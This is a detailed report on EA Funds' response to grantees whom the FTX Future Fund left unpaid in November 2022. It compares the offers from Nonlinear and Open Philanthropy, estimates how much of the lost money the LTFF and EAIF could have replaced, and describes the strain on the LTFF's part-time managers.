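# EA Funds' November 2022 offer to grantees left unpaid by the FTX Future Fund

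## The FTX Future Fund's collapse and the funds that remained

In November 2022, EA Funds invited people whose promised grants from the FTX Future Fund had not arrived to apply to two of its own funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). EA Funds pools donations into several themed funds. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them had come to think that preventing catastrophes from advanced AI or pandemics was among the best ways to do this. The Future Fund paid for a lot of that work in 2022, mainly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the grants stopped.

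### How the Future Fund gave money

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable side of Bankman-Fried's business. The fund's launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, listed a team of four: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined later. The team planned to spend at least $100 million in the first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

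The team was small for the amount of money it had to give away, and it treated this difficulty as its main research question for the year. In a June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported making 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, through three routes.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | On AI | Under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | about $31M | 60 | 110 |
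| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 15 | 6 |
| Staff | 25 | about $73M | 1 | 3 |

(The dollar figures are rounded, so they do not quite add up to $132 million.)

The Future Fund gave outside regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, which they used to nominate people and projects for grants. Staff screened the nominations, mostly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The pilot grew from 20 regrantors in February to more than 100 by early April, and the fund set aside over $100 million for the trial. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

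The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March, and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the team funded 4%. The team had hoped to hear from technology founders outside its usual circles but mostly didn't, and the applications it liked tended to come from people already working on these problems or from within effective altruism. Most of these people might have gone to EA Funds anyway.

The staff's own grants were few and large. The biggest, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own.

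Most of the money went to a few organisations, but many recipients were individuals who received modest sums. Grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the total, while the 119 smallest shared about $2 million. Seventy-six grants, worth $20 million, were for AI, and regrantors had found most of those recipients. Recipients included organisations such as Ought, which received $5 million for a research assistant built on language models, and people at the start of their careers. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mainly in AI safety.

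Bankman-Fried's giving had no endowment behind it. In an October 2022 interview with the New York Times, quoted in a story that Khaleej Times reprinted, he called it "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he wasn't liquid enough for an endowment to make sense. Grants that the Future Fund had approved but not yet sent therefore depended on FTX's ability to keep paying.

### The resignation and the unpaid grants

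The team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), the day before the bankruptcy filing. Some later accounts give the 11th. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The five signatories could no longer process grants, and they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. They gave an email address and promised to answer what questions they could in a personal capacity. They didn't say how many grants were unpaid or how much money was missing.

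The total promised is easier to establish than the total unpaid. The Future Fund's own tally, cited by Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* and Reevely (2022) in *FTX's charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars*, shows that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. Many grantees had already received their money, so this figure overstates their losses, though it is sometimes repeated as the amount they lost. It is also an inexact measure of promises. The fund's list still included $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a research organisation that had turned the money down after its own checks. The fund updated the list only once a quarter, so it left out any grants the team approved in the autumn.

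The only real figure for the unpaid grants, about $90 million, comes from one anonymous source in a Bloomberg story of 30 November 2022, reprinted by FA Magazine as *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. A month earlier, the FTX Foundation had said it had given away the same amount through the Future Fund. If both figures are right, promises had reached about $180 million by November, which would fit a list that stood at $160 million in September and was still growing. But both figures are uncertain, and the New York Times could not establish how much of the foundation's $90 million had reached recipients and how much was waiting to be paid in instalments.

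Some of the individual losses are better established, because the recipients confirmed them to Bloomberg. The largest was almost $14 million, promised in March to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. That would be around 15% of the $90 million. The Institute for Progress, promised almost $500,000, and a Harvard undergraduate, promised $30,000, also received nothing. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit building a tool against misinformation, is harder to classify. It had received its $500,000, but the fund had told it to expect as much as $30 million in 2023, and it had made detailed plans for that money. Neither the $160 million nor the $90 million comes with a breakdown showing how much money AI safety work lost.

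Korbinian Kettnaker, whom Howcroft (2023) interviewed for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, was one of the grantees left unpaid. He began a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. A Future Fund grant of $158,000 was to go towards tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not come by November, but this had not seemed alarming because the first bill wasn't due until the end of term. When Kettnaker read the news about FTX, he did not at first connect it with his grant. The college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

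Howcroft does not report whether Kettnaker applied to EA Funds or to anyone else in effective altruism. Kettnaker had already started the work, relying on promised funding, and had less than three months to replace the whole sum.

People whom the Future Fund had already paid worried about clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy so that creditors can share it. Under US law, the estate can generally seek to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it for insiders. Here the 90-day window began in mid-August 2022. The risk depended largely on which account a grant had come from. The FTX Foundation, which paid most of the grants, had not filed for bankruptcy. But some grants that did not count as charitable under the tax code had come from North Dimension Inc., a company that was part of the bankruptcy.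 Bloomberg's source put the North Dimension grants inside the 90-day window at around $10 million. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, had received $25,000 by wire from North Dimension in May and had spent it.

The threat stayed vague for a long time. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month or risk legal action, but it did not name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had been in touch, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. The estate had two years from the filing to bring a claim, and that period has since run out. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a later forum post, adds that people with large grants outside the United States might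 still want a lawyer's opinion. In the winter of 2022, though, grantees who had been paid could not be sure they would be allowed to keep the money, and some did not want to keep it.

### The funds that remained

EA Funds was older than the Future Fund and much smaller. It started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism and became a separate project in 2020. EA Funds and the Centre both legally remained part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, so the offer to unpaid grantees came from within the same pair of charities as the largest known unpaid grantee. Caleb Parikh ran EA Funds in 2022. Besides the LTFF and the EAIF, it had an animal welfare fund and a global health fund.

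The LTFF aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI. The EAIF paid for projects that support the effective altruism community and its work. In a 2021 call for applications, EA Funds said the two funds had dropped fixed rounds and that anyone could apply at any time. They aimed to decide most cases within 21 days, all within 42, and urgent ones within a few days. They would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. The examples given were scholarships, career exploration, local groups, new ventures, and money to free academics from teaching. The Future Fund's regrantors had been paying for much of the same work. The two funds would also make grants anonymously, without public reporting, which gives applicants privacy but makes the grants harder to count.

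Each fund relied on a few fund managers, who evaluated applications, usually part-time. In 2021 the LTFF had four, plus a guest manager. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder in the field. Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, joined Open Philanthropy the month FTX collapsed. People who worked at both organizations were volunteers at EA Funds.

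Open Philanthropy also supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs, roughly $700,000 a year, according to EA Funds' 2023 announcement of a plan to become more independent. Claire Zabel, who supervised both Bergal and Daniel at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK and met Parikh regularly to give advice. None of this was improper, and EA Funds published the details itself. But these ties meant that the loss of the Future Fund left the field more dependent on one donor than a list of surviving funds would suggest.

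On 16 November, Open Philanthropy also invited Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and building the community around these fields to ask it for help. The invitation covered people who had never received some or all of their money, and people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, though Open Philanthropy warned the second group not to assume that it would help. It lists $753,162 in support for individual grantees who had to change their career plans. Many of the programme's other grants, including those to organisations, are listed elsewhere, so Open Philanthropy spent at least this much on affected grantees.

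The LTFF made about $10 million in grants in 2022, and the EAIF made a similar amount. At that rate, the two funds would have needed more than four years to replace $90 million, even if they funded nothing else. The Future Fund's first 119 awards of under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, which a fund of the LTFF's size could plausibly have covered if those were the grants left unpaid. No published breakdown by size shows whether they were.

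## What EA Funds offered and to whom

The text, exact date and author of EA Funds' invitation have not surfaced, so most of its terms are unknown. Two other funders made offers to the same grantees within a few days of each other in November 2022, and both published their terms. Several people waiting for money from EA Funds publicly described what happened to them.

### The missing invitation

EA Funds would most likely have posted any invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One of the forum's topic pages, *FTX-collapse-related resources*, gathers posts that offered help after the collapse, but none is from EA Funds. The page includes Open Philanthropy's call for applications, emergency money from a small nonprofit called Nonlinear, a round of very small grants for AI safety, a job-matching service, a peer support network and advice on the legal risks.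 EA Funds also has no entry in the monthly round-up *EA Organization Updates* (Lizka, 2022), published on 19 November, for which organisations wrote their own news.

These gaps don't prove much, because the topic page leaves out offers that people made in comments. For example, it omits an offer from Neil Chilson of Stand Together, a large philanthropic organisation. He commented on the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues, asking grantees whose work promoted technological innovation to email him. EA Funds could have made its offer in a comment, in an email to grantees or on its application page.

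The closest thing to a public record of the offer is a remark that Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, made on the forum in December, and it doesn't include any terms. Answering a question about late payments, he suggested that people applying to EA Funds because of the FTX crash might also try Open Philanthropy's programme for affected grantees. So he expected such applicants and didn't mind if they applied to both funders.

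Both funds took applications all year round, so grantees could have applied without an invitation. A special offer would have had to add something, such as priority or a more lenient standard, but there is no record that EA Funds promised either. There is also no record of a deadline or a separate size limit.

Grantees probably went to the fund that normally covered their kind of work, such as the LTFF for someone who had lost a stipend for AI safety research or the EAIF for someone running a student group. But the Future Fund had paid for a wider range of work than these two funds covered. Goodly Labs' tool against misinformation, for example, would not have fitted easily into either.

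EAIF applicants can say on the EA Funds application page that they need an answer within a few days, but the fund promises only to see what it can do. The page is undated and describes the usual arrangements, so it doesn't show whether EA Funds handled unpaid grantees' applications first in November 2022.

The two most important unknowns are whether EA Funds held these applicants to its usual funding bar, the minimum expected value it requires of an application, and whether people who had already received Future Fund money and feared a clawback could ask for a replacement. The other two funders' terms show how much these points mattered.

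### What Nonlinear and Open Philanthropy offered

Nonlinear was the first to offer help, on 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each in bridge funding to keep them going until they found something larger. The application form took under ten minutes. Nonlinear modelled the scheme on Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research quickly. The money came from Nonlinear's own budget and private donors, and none came from FTX.

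Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on the scheme, wrote on 4 December that Nonlinear was prioritising people in a personal financial emergency and projects that would otherwise have to stop. Of roughly 40 applicants, about eight had said they needed an answer in less than a week, and one in less than three days, so the EAIF's usual three weeks would have been too slow for them.

Even small sums raised the clawback problem. One reader asked Woods and colleagues whether, if an organisation had spent half of a $100 Future Fund grant and Nonlinear then gave it $10, the bankruptcy estate could take all $60. Another reader answered that clawbacks would take months or years, and that anyone who expected to hold on to emergency money for that long probably shouldn't be getting it. That is a good practical reason to keep bridge grants small and quick, though it doesn't settle the legal question. When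 Nonlinear closed its applications, it sent people to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund "or other funders", without naming EA Funds.

Open Philanthropy's offer was for larger needs. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* opened applications to unpaid grantees, those who wanted to return their money, and people whom the collapse had hurt less directly, such as someone expecting money from an organisation that had itself been counting on the Future Fund. A grantee with plenty of cash left could still apply. According to one applicant, the form's instructions were for people to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new.

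The standard was the normal one for Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes, which aim to improve the far future, and it was rising. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, had explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. Without the FTX Foundation, more projects would be competing for Open Philanthropy's money. Its available capital had also fallen over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and more people were doing this work. Karnofsky didn't yet know how far the standard would rise, so he paused most new longtermist commitments, hoping to have more clarity within a month or so. During the pause, Open Philanthropy still considered urgent requests that looked very likely to meet the new standard, especially small ones. It announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023.

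EA Funds staff planned to consider the benefits of stability and continuity when assessing unpaid grantees' applications. They aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there was none. But they warned that doubtful cases could take longer, and that they might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants.

Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about how much the Future Fund's approval should count. One argued that a good deal of judgement had already gone into choosing these projects, and that Open Philanthropy could ask the former team which grants they were most enthusiastic about. This reader thought extra money should now do an unusual amount of good, since the projects had lost only their funding, but accepted that the bar had to rise somewhat. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was good, and that if the weakest fifth weren't worth funding,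 they should close, perhaps with three months' money to help people move on. The Future Fund's approval probably deserved less weight for the regrants, which staff had only screened, than for the grants that staff had chosen themselves.

For people who had already been paid, a funder could promise to cover any clawback, which would be cheaper than replacing their money. When a reader suggested this, an Open Philanthropy staff member said they didn't expect to offer it, but that anyone worried should still apply. Another reader pointed out that such a promise might encourage the lawsuits it was meant to insure against. A rich funder's backing would make a graduate student with no assets much more worth suing.

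The three offers suited different people:

| Grantee's situation | Nonlinear | Open Philanthropy | EA Funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a few thousand dollars within days | The main purpose of the offer | Possible, if the work was very likely to clear the bar | No special terms known |
| Lost a six-figure grant for AI safety | A stopgap only | Eligible, at a rising bar | Within the LTFF's usual range |
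| Was paid, but wants to return the money | Eligible for a bridge grant | Could apply, with no assurance of help | Not known |
| Works outside AI, biosecurity and community building | Eligible for a bridge grant | Generally not eligible, though staff approached some people directly | Only if the project fitted one of the two funds |

For a grantee like Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge PhD student, Nonlinear's limit would have covered only a small part of the first year. Open Philanthropy could have replaced the whole grant, but only if its staff counted the philosophy of computer science as work on AI risk. The LTFF was used to funding scholarships, and on its usual timetable it would have answered a November application before his college's deadline.

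### From approval to payment

On 6 December 2022, someone asked on the forum why EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) seemed to have stopped making grants and paying those it had already approved. The questioner had heard that some applicants had received an email confirming a pause and that others had not been paid their approved grants, but could not find an official announcement.

The clearest account came from High Impact Engineers, which had been waiting for a grant approved in September. About three weeks before giving this account, the group was told that Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that EA Funds belonged to, had paused its grantmaking and payments. Over the following weeks, it learned that the grant would go ahead, and it signed an agreement. It then heard that the finance team was still holding up the transfer, but was given no further explanation.

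This means the pause began in mid-November, around the time Nonlinear and Open Philanthropy were making their offers. If EA Funds sent its invitation in the same days, it was asking people to apply while its parent charities were holding back money from grantees EA Funds had already approved.

Parikh's answer was more reassuring. He wrote that EA Funds was still evaluating applications and paying grants, though both were slower than usual, particularly payments of large grants. It had told most of its grantees about the delays. Anyone who needed a decision within two weeks could email him with "URGENT" in the subject line, the reason for the hurry, and the latest decision and payment dates that would still make the grant worthwhile. This is the only documented fast track at EA Funds from these weeks, and he offered it to anyone with an urgent application, whether or not they had lost a Future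 Fund grant.

The two accounts are compatible. Effective Ventures probably stopped all payments in mid-November and slowly resumed them by early December. The pause probably affected the LTFF too. Although the question was about the EAIF, Parikh answered for EA Funds as a whole, and the message to High Impact Engineers was about Effective Ventures' payments in general. However, none of the people who described a delayed payment mentioned an LTFF grant.

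Parikh didn't say why. The most likely reason is legal caution, since Effective Ventures had itself received FTX money and might have had to return some of it. One forum user wrote that FTX might have been insolvent for years, which would expose old donations as well as recent ones. The user added that US bankruptcy law's special protection for charitable gifts applies to gifts from individuals, and much of this money had come from companies. The total claim might then exceed what Effective Ventures could freely spend. If the donations meant for EA Funds weren't legally ring-fenced, creditors might be able to reach those too.

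He had no inside knowledge and presented this as a worst case. It would explain why lawyers might want to stop money leaving the charities until they understood the claims against them. After the collapse, at least one person had wondered whether giving to EA Funds might be the best way to help affected grantees. The worst case gave donors a reason not to donate, and he himself decided to send nothing through Effective Ventures that year. He proposed that another charity hold new donations and pay them out on EA Funds' recommendation.

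Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to charity and that shared the same legal entities, announced that both entities were solvent and would be even without the money they had received from FTX. It planned to keep accepting donations and passing them on. The announcement addressed the fear of imminent collapse but didn't explain the delays. Even a solvent charity can have good reasons to check each large payment while it faces a possible claim.

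No announcement gives a date when payments returned to normal. One group that had complained of a pause reported in December that its case was resolved. Forecasters on a prediction market gave EA Funds about a 90% chance of resuming funding before 30 January 2023. Others were still waiting, including a city group that had stopped hiring for a post and hoped to start again in the new year, and someone who had applied to the EAIF about a week earlier and asked whether a decision was possible before the end of 2022.

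## How many applied and how much was covered

Caleb Parikh implied in December 2022 that people were applying to EA Funds because of the FTX crash, but he did not say how many. Neither the LTFF nor the EAIF appears to have published how many unpaid grantees applied, how many it funded, or how much of the lost money it replaced.

The closest thing to an official statement comes from Asya Bergal, then the LTFF's chair, who wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) that FTX's collapse had brought the fund more applications. She didn't say how many, or how many came from people who had lost a promised grant rather than people who would otherwise have applied to the Future Fund later. The second group could easily be larger, since the Future Fund's open call alone had drawn over 1,700 applications.

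### The totals around the missing count

Both funds did publish overall figures, though for different periods.

| Fund and period | Applications | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | not given | 327 | $12.16M |
| EAIF, 2022 | 595 | 264 | $11.27M |
| EAIF, 1 January to 5 June 2023 | 280 | 83 | $2.08M |

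(The EAIF figures are for grants it recommended. The LTFF's $12.16 million is what it had paid out.)

Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, the LTFF's applications roughly quadrupled and its grants rose almost eightfold. Little of this growth can be credited to the collapse, because more than eight months of that later year came before the bankruptcy and the fund had been growing since it dropped fixed rounds in 2021. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covered only 18 grantees and $982,469. Bergal later said she was mainly responsible for the growth in applications.

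Monthly figures are more useful. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, the LTFF averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The increase in 2023 was 21 a month, or about 85 extra applications from January to April. If all of these came from grantees left unpaid by the Future Fund, they would be a noticeable group, but the average had already risen by 34 a month in 2022, mostly before the collapse.

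The 85 could also be too low or too high. The 2022 average includes the seven weeks after the bankruptcy, so a rush of applications in those weeks would have raised the baseline and made the later increase look smaller. But some of the increase probably had nothing to do with FTX. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's fund managers, noted in the same report that concern about AI risk had recently become more prominent, and thought this might draw more people into the field.

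The LTFF's acceptance rate is also not enough to work out how many of the 85 applications led to grants. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications over the sixteen months, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications it turned down quickly without a full evaluation). Future Fund grantees might have been accepted more often than average, because the Future Fund had already approved their work, or less often, because the LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal's figures for the year to March 2023 also give a lower rate of 30% (263 grants from 878 applications), probably because some applications were still undecided or had been withdrawn.

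The EAIF's figures changed less. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) reports 595 applications in 2022, about 50 a month, and 280 in just over five months of 2023, about 54 a month. The fund accepted 51% of the applications it fully evaluated in 2022 and 43% of those it had decided by June 2023. Here too, the growth had come earlier. *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021) reports 58 applications to the EAIF after desk rejections in the first quarter of 2021, compared with an average of about 130 a quarter in 2022.

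The EAIF had also become more selective before the collapse. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *September-December 2021*, put its acceptance rate for the first four months of 2022 at just under 71%, but the rate for the whole year was 51%. If applications arrived evenly and the fund had kept accepting 71% of them through October, the rate for the year would have been about 59% even if it had rejected everyone after that, so the fall must have started before November.

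The amounts requested from EAIF suggest that few people applied to it in 2023 to replace large grants. Applicants asked for $77.8 million in 2022, an average of about $131,000 each, but only $17.1 million in the first five months of 2023, or about $61,000 each. A single request for the almost $14 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism had lost would have made up most of the 2023 total. But applicants may have asked for less because they knew money was short, and the 2022 total includes anyone who applied in November or December of that year.

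The LTFF was also far smaller than the Future Fund. The $9.1 million it paid out in the year to March 2023 is about 7% of the roughly $132 million in grants that the Future Fund had reported by mid-2022. This percentage is not the share of unpaid grants that the LTFF covered, because most of the $9.1 million went out before any grantees were left unpaid, and the Future Fund had already paid many of the grants in its $132 million.

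### What the lists of grants show

The LTFF's payout report lists about 260 of its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, each with a recipient (sometimes anonymous), a one-line purpose, an amount and the month of the decision. None of these entries mentions FTX or describes a grant as replacing a lost one, and the longer write-ups don't identify any replacements either. One write-up, for a $22,000 grant for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions FTX's collapse, but only because Habryka had since become keener to support a wider range of communities.

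Two small grants may have replaced Future Fund money. In February 2023 the LTFF gave an anonymous recipient $11,560 as a two-month stipend and "bridge funding" to finish a report on AI governance. The EAIF gave $15,500 to an anonymous biosecurity researcher with an emergency funding shortfall, as a six-month salary for moving from a PhD to a more useful career. The fund relied mostly on references from biosecurity experts because it had no time to form its own view. The researcher tried out for several jobs, decided to go back and finish the PhD, and planned to return the remaining $5,500. Barnes and Zhang don't say what caused the researcher's shortfall, which could have been FTX's collapse or something else.

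Some of the grants may have been replacements, though none is labelled as one. The one-line purposes describe the work a grant will pay for, so a six-month stipend for alignment research would read the same whether or not the Future Fund had first promised to pay for it. Parts of the Future Fund's grant lists survive in archives, and someone could look for names that also appear on EA Funds' list. But a match wouldn't show that the Future Fund grant had gone unpaid, or that the EA Funds grant paid for the same work.

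The list also omits grants to 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them and asked the LTFF not to report their grants publicly. In a forum discussion of the report, one of the fund's managers said that most people who ask for privacy don't want a public association with effective altruism. People who had just lost money in the movement's biggest scandal may have felt this more strongly.

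The dates are more informative than the descriptions. These are the listed LTFF grants by month of decision, from two months before the collapse:

| Month | Listed grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 19 | $731,000 |
| October 2022 | 17 | $792,000 |
| November 2022 | 19 | $486,000 |
| December 2022 | 3 | $257,000 |
| January 2023 | 13 | $343,000 |
| February 2023 | 17 | $378,000 |
| March 2023 | 29 | $1,191,000 |
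| April 2023 | 16 | $550,000 |

The LTFF typically took about a month to answer applications, so most of the November grants were probably for applications sent before the bankruptcy. The list has only three grants for December, when the first answers to stranded grantees would have been due. One went to a rationality organisation, one to someone investigating options in AI alignment, and one towards stipends for participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The payment pause at Effective Ventures may have contributed to the dip, although the list gives the dates of decisions, not payments.

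Korbinian Kettnaker's college had given him until 31 January to replace $158,000. In December and January, the fund decided on 16 listed grants worth about $600,000 in total. Only two were explicitly for PhD students, for $8,000 and $2,305.

Spending recovered in March, but the LTFF averaged about 16 listed grants a month from December to April, about the same as from January to October 2022, and the dollar total was lower in the later months. If stranded grantees received many of the later grants, other applicants must have received fewer than before. Half of the 78 listed grants from December to April were for $15,000 or less, and only three were larger than the one Kettnaker had lost. The fund could replace a lost summer stipend much more easily than several years of lost salary.

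### An upper limit

These figures give a rough upper limit on what the two funds could have replaced. The LTFF's listed grants from November to April total $3.2 million. It recommended $13.0 million over the full sixteen months, but the listed grants add up to about $10 million, so roughly $3 million is missing from the list. If all of the missing money went out after the collapse, and all the money from November onwards went to grantees the Future Fund had left unpaid, the LTFF would have replaced about $6.2 million.

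The EAIF recommended $2.1 million from January to early June 2023. If it kept to its average 2022 pace during the last seven weeks of 2022, it recommended about $1.5 million more in that period. That would bring the total for both funds to just under $10 million, or about 11% of the $90 million reportedly left unpaid.

The true share must be much lower, because the funds also made their ordinary grants in these months. For example, the LTFF paid for another twelve episodes of an AI safety podcast that it had supported before, and the EAIF paid to print copies of a book about charity for Australian readers. The $90 million figure is uncertain, but the two funds could have replaced half of the losses by the spring of 2023 only if the figure is several times too high.

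A better figure now looks unlikely. Someone would need to go back through the applications to get a proper count, and the LTFF's managers have since decided to step back and close the fund, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

### What other funders paid

The other rescue efforts are only slightly better documented. Open Philanthropy looked for donors who might add more than $250,000 each, either to its own effort or to a separate one for the same grantees. Five months after its call for applications, a reader asked under Open Philanthropy's post how many grants the programme had made, if any, and for how much, but nobody answered in that thread.

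Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals, which is only part of what the programme paid and less than five times what Kettnaker lost. It doesn't seem to have published a total for the programme or how many applicants were turned down.

Funding all of Nonlinear's roughly 40 early applicants would have cost under $400,000. The forum post *Crowdfunding to Rescue FTX Grants* appeared on 15 November, but there is no record of how much money it raised, if any.

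## The strain on the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was already struggling to keep up with applications when FTX collapsed, and nearly all of its managers had other jobs. Any unpaid grantees who applied joined the existing queue. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal explained what caused the delays and took a fair share of the blame.

### Where applications waited

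Fund managers generally worked on the LTFF for 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal thought their hours might be falling. The fund asked for at least five hours, but in practice people did less. Caleb Parikh was the only full-time employee at EA Funds, and he looked after four funds.

The chair assigned each application to one manager, who read it, wrote notes and gave it a tentative score. Other managers would then read the notes and vote, according to the process the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) sketched when it advertised for a new chair. By 2023 most applications were evaluated by only one manager, and Bergal checked the result, though large or borderline grants tended to get more readers. Staff at Effective Ventures carried out due diligence on approved grants and sent the money.

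An application could therefore get stuck with its evaluator or with Bergal, who also tracked everyone's deadlines. The chair had once been an ordinary manager who also assigned applications, but Bergal now felt she was "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely spoke to one another.

The fund's median reply time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over its whole history was 54 days, though Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. The two figures cover different periods, but the large gap suggests that a few people waited a very long time. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, gave similar figures in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* and called them "obviously very bad" (Zhang, 2023).

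The application form had warned that the fund "may or may not" have the capacity to answer urgent applications in time. Bergal decided this was too weak. The new wording said the LTFF was "low on capacity" and might miss an applicant's deadline, and it encouraged anyone in a hurry to apply to other funders as well. She still wanted urgent applications, because the fund answered many of them in time. But in September 2023 another part of the website still promised an answer within eight weeks.

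The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, or about 17 a week. If six managers each worked 3 to 10 hours a week, they had 18 to 60 hours in total, or roughly 1 to 3.5 hours per application for reading, checking references, writing notes, discussion and email. Six is an assumption, since the number of managers kept changing. One manager estimated the fund's staffing at about 1.5 full-time equivalents, which is 60 hours a week if full time is 40, so the upper end may be closer to the truth. The fund also rejected some applications quickly, which left more time for the others.

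### How much of the strain came from FTX

Bergal thought the collapse had made things worse in three ways. The fund received more applications, each decision was harder and mattered more because there was less money in the field overall, and at least one fund manager was "overwhelmingly busy" with the aftermath.

Using the fund's monthly averages, the same calculation gives an idea of how much the extra applications and the loss of a manager mattered:

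| Period | Applications a month | Hours per application |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021, six managers | 35 | 2.2 to 7.4 |
| 2022, six managers | 69 | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| Early 2023, six managers | 90 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Early 2023, five managers | 90 | 0.7 to 2.4 |

(The six managers and the 3 to 10 hours are held constant to make the periods comparable.)

On these assumptions, the time available for each application halved between 2021 and 2022, mostly before the collapse. It then fell by about another third if the fund also lost one manager. The collapse probably accounts for the smaller part of the decline, but it came when the fund had little spare capacity left.

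The table doesn't show that decisions also became harder, which may have mattered just as much. When money is plentiful, a manager can approve a decent application without worrying much about what else the money could do. After the LTFF raised its funding bar, managers had to choose between borderline projects that the fund would have supported a year earlier. One manager said in the September discussion that this seemed to be leading to more deliberation over each grant.

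Bergal also pointed to an earlier change that she had pushed for, from three rounds a year to rolling applications. Managers had been able to set aside a busy stretch for each round. After the change, they had to work steadily all year and keep track of many separate deadlines, with no boss at the fund to hold them to it. She still thought the change had been good for the fund's impact, because it brought in applications that other funders never saw.

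Turnover added to the work. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time at the fund, and Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined and then left, generally to focus on other work. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund, so each departure made her more of a bottleneck.

She did think the fund had become significantly less reliable over the past year, "especially in the last eight months". There is no more direct statement of FTX's effect. The fund doesn't seem to have published reply times from before and after the collapse, though a reader asked for them twice.

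In the discussion that Zhang hosted, one critic thought the fund was failing at the basics. The average included easy decisions as well as hard ones, and people whose deadlines had passed sometimes had to send several emails to find out what was happening. A fund manager replied that the fund would have been "totally rocking it" if its volume hadn't grown about fivefold in one to two years, especially in the last eight months. The published figures don't quite support that timing, since the fivefold growth took more than two years and mostly came before the collapse. The critic answered that a sudden surge might excuse a couple of bad months, but that a fund should adapt to one lasting eight months or more.

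Zhang largely agreed with the critic. Parikh accepted that the fund should be faster and set more accurate expectations, but he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that about 80% of foundations take longer than two months to reply. That's a reasonable defence of the LTFF as a foundation, but it's less comforting to a grantee who has already started work and has rent to pay.

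### Who did well under a part-time system

The managers' part-time work may also have affected who got the money. Commenting on Bergal's reflections, a former fund manager said that managers had little time or training but a fair amount of power. According to this manager, they relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew were much more likely to be funded, while evaluating an unfamiliar idea or a new organisation with a large budget took too long. The former manager had left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures after the collapse, and then decided not to return, partly because of doubts about moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

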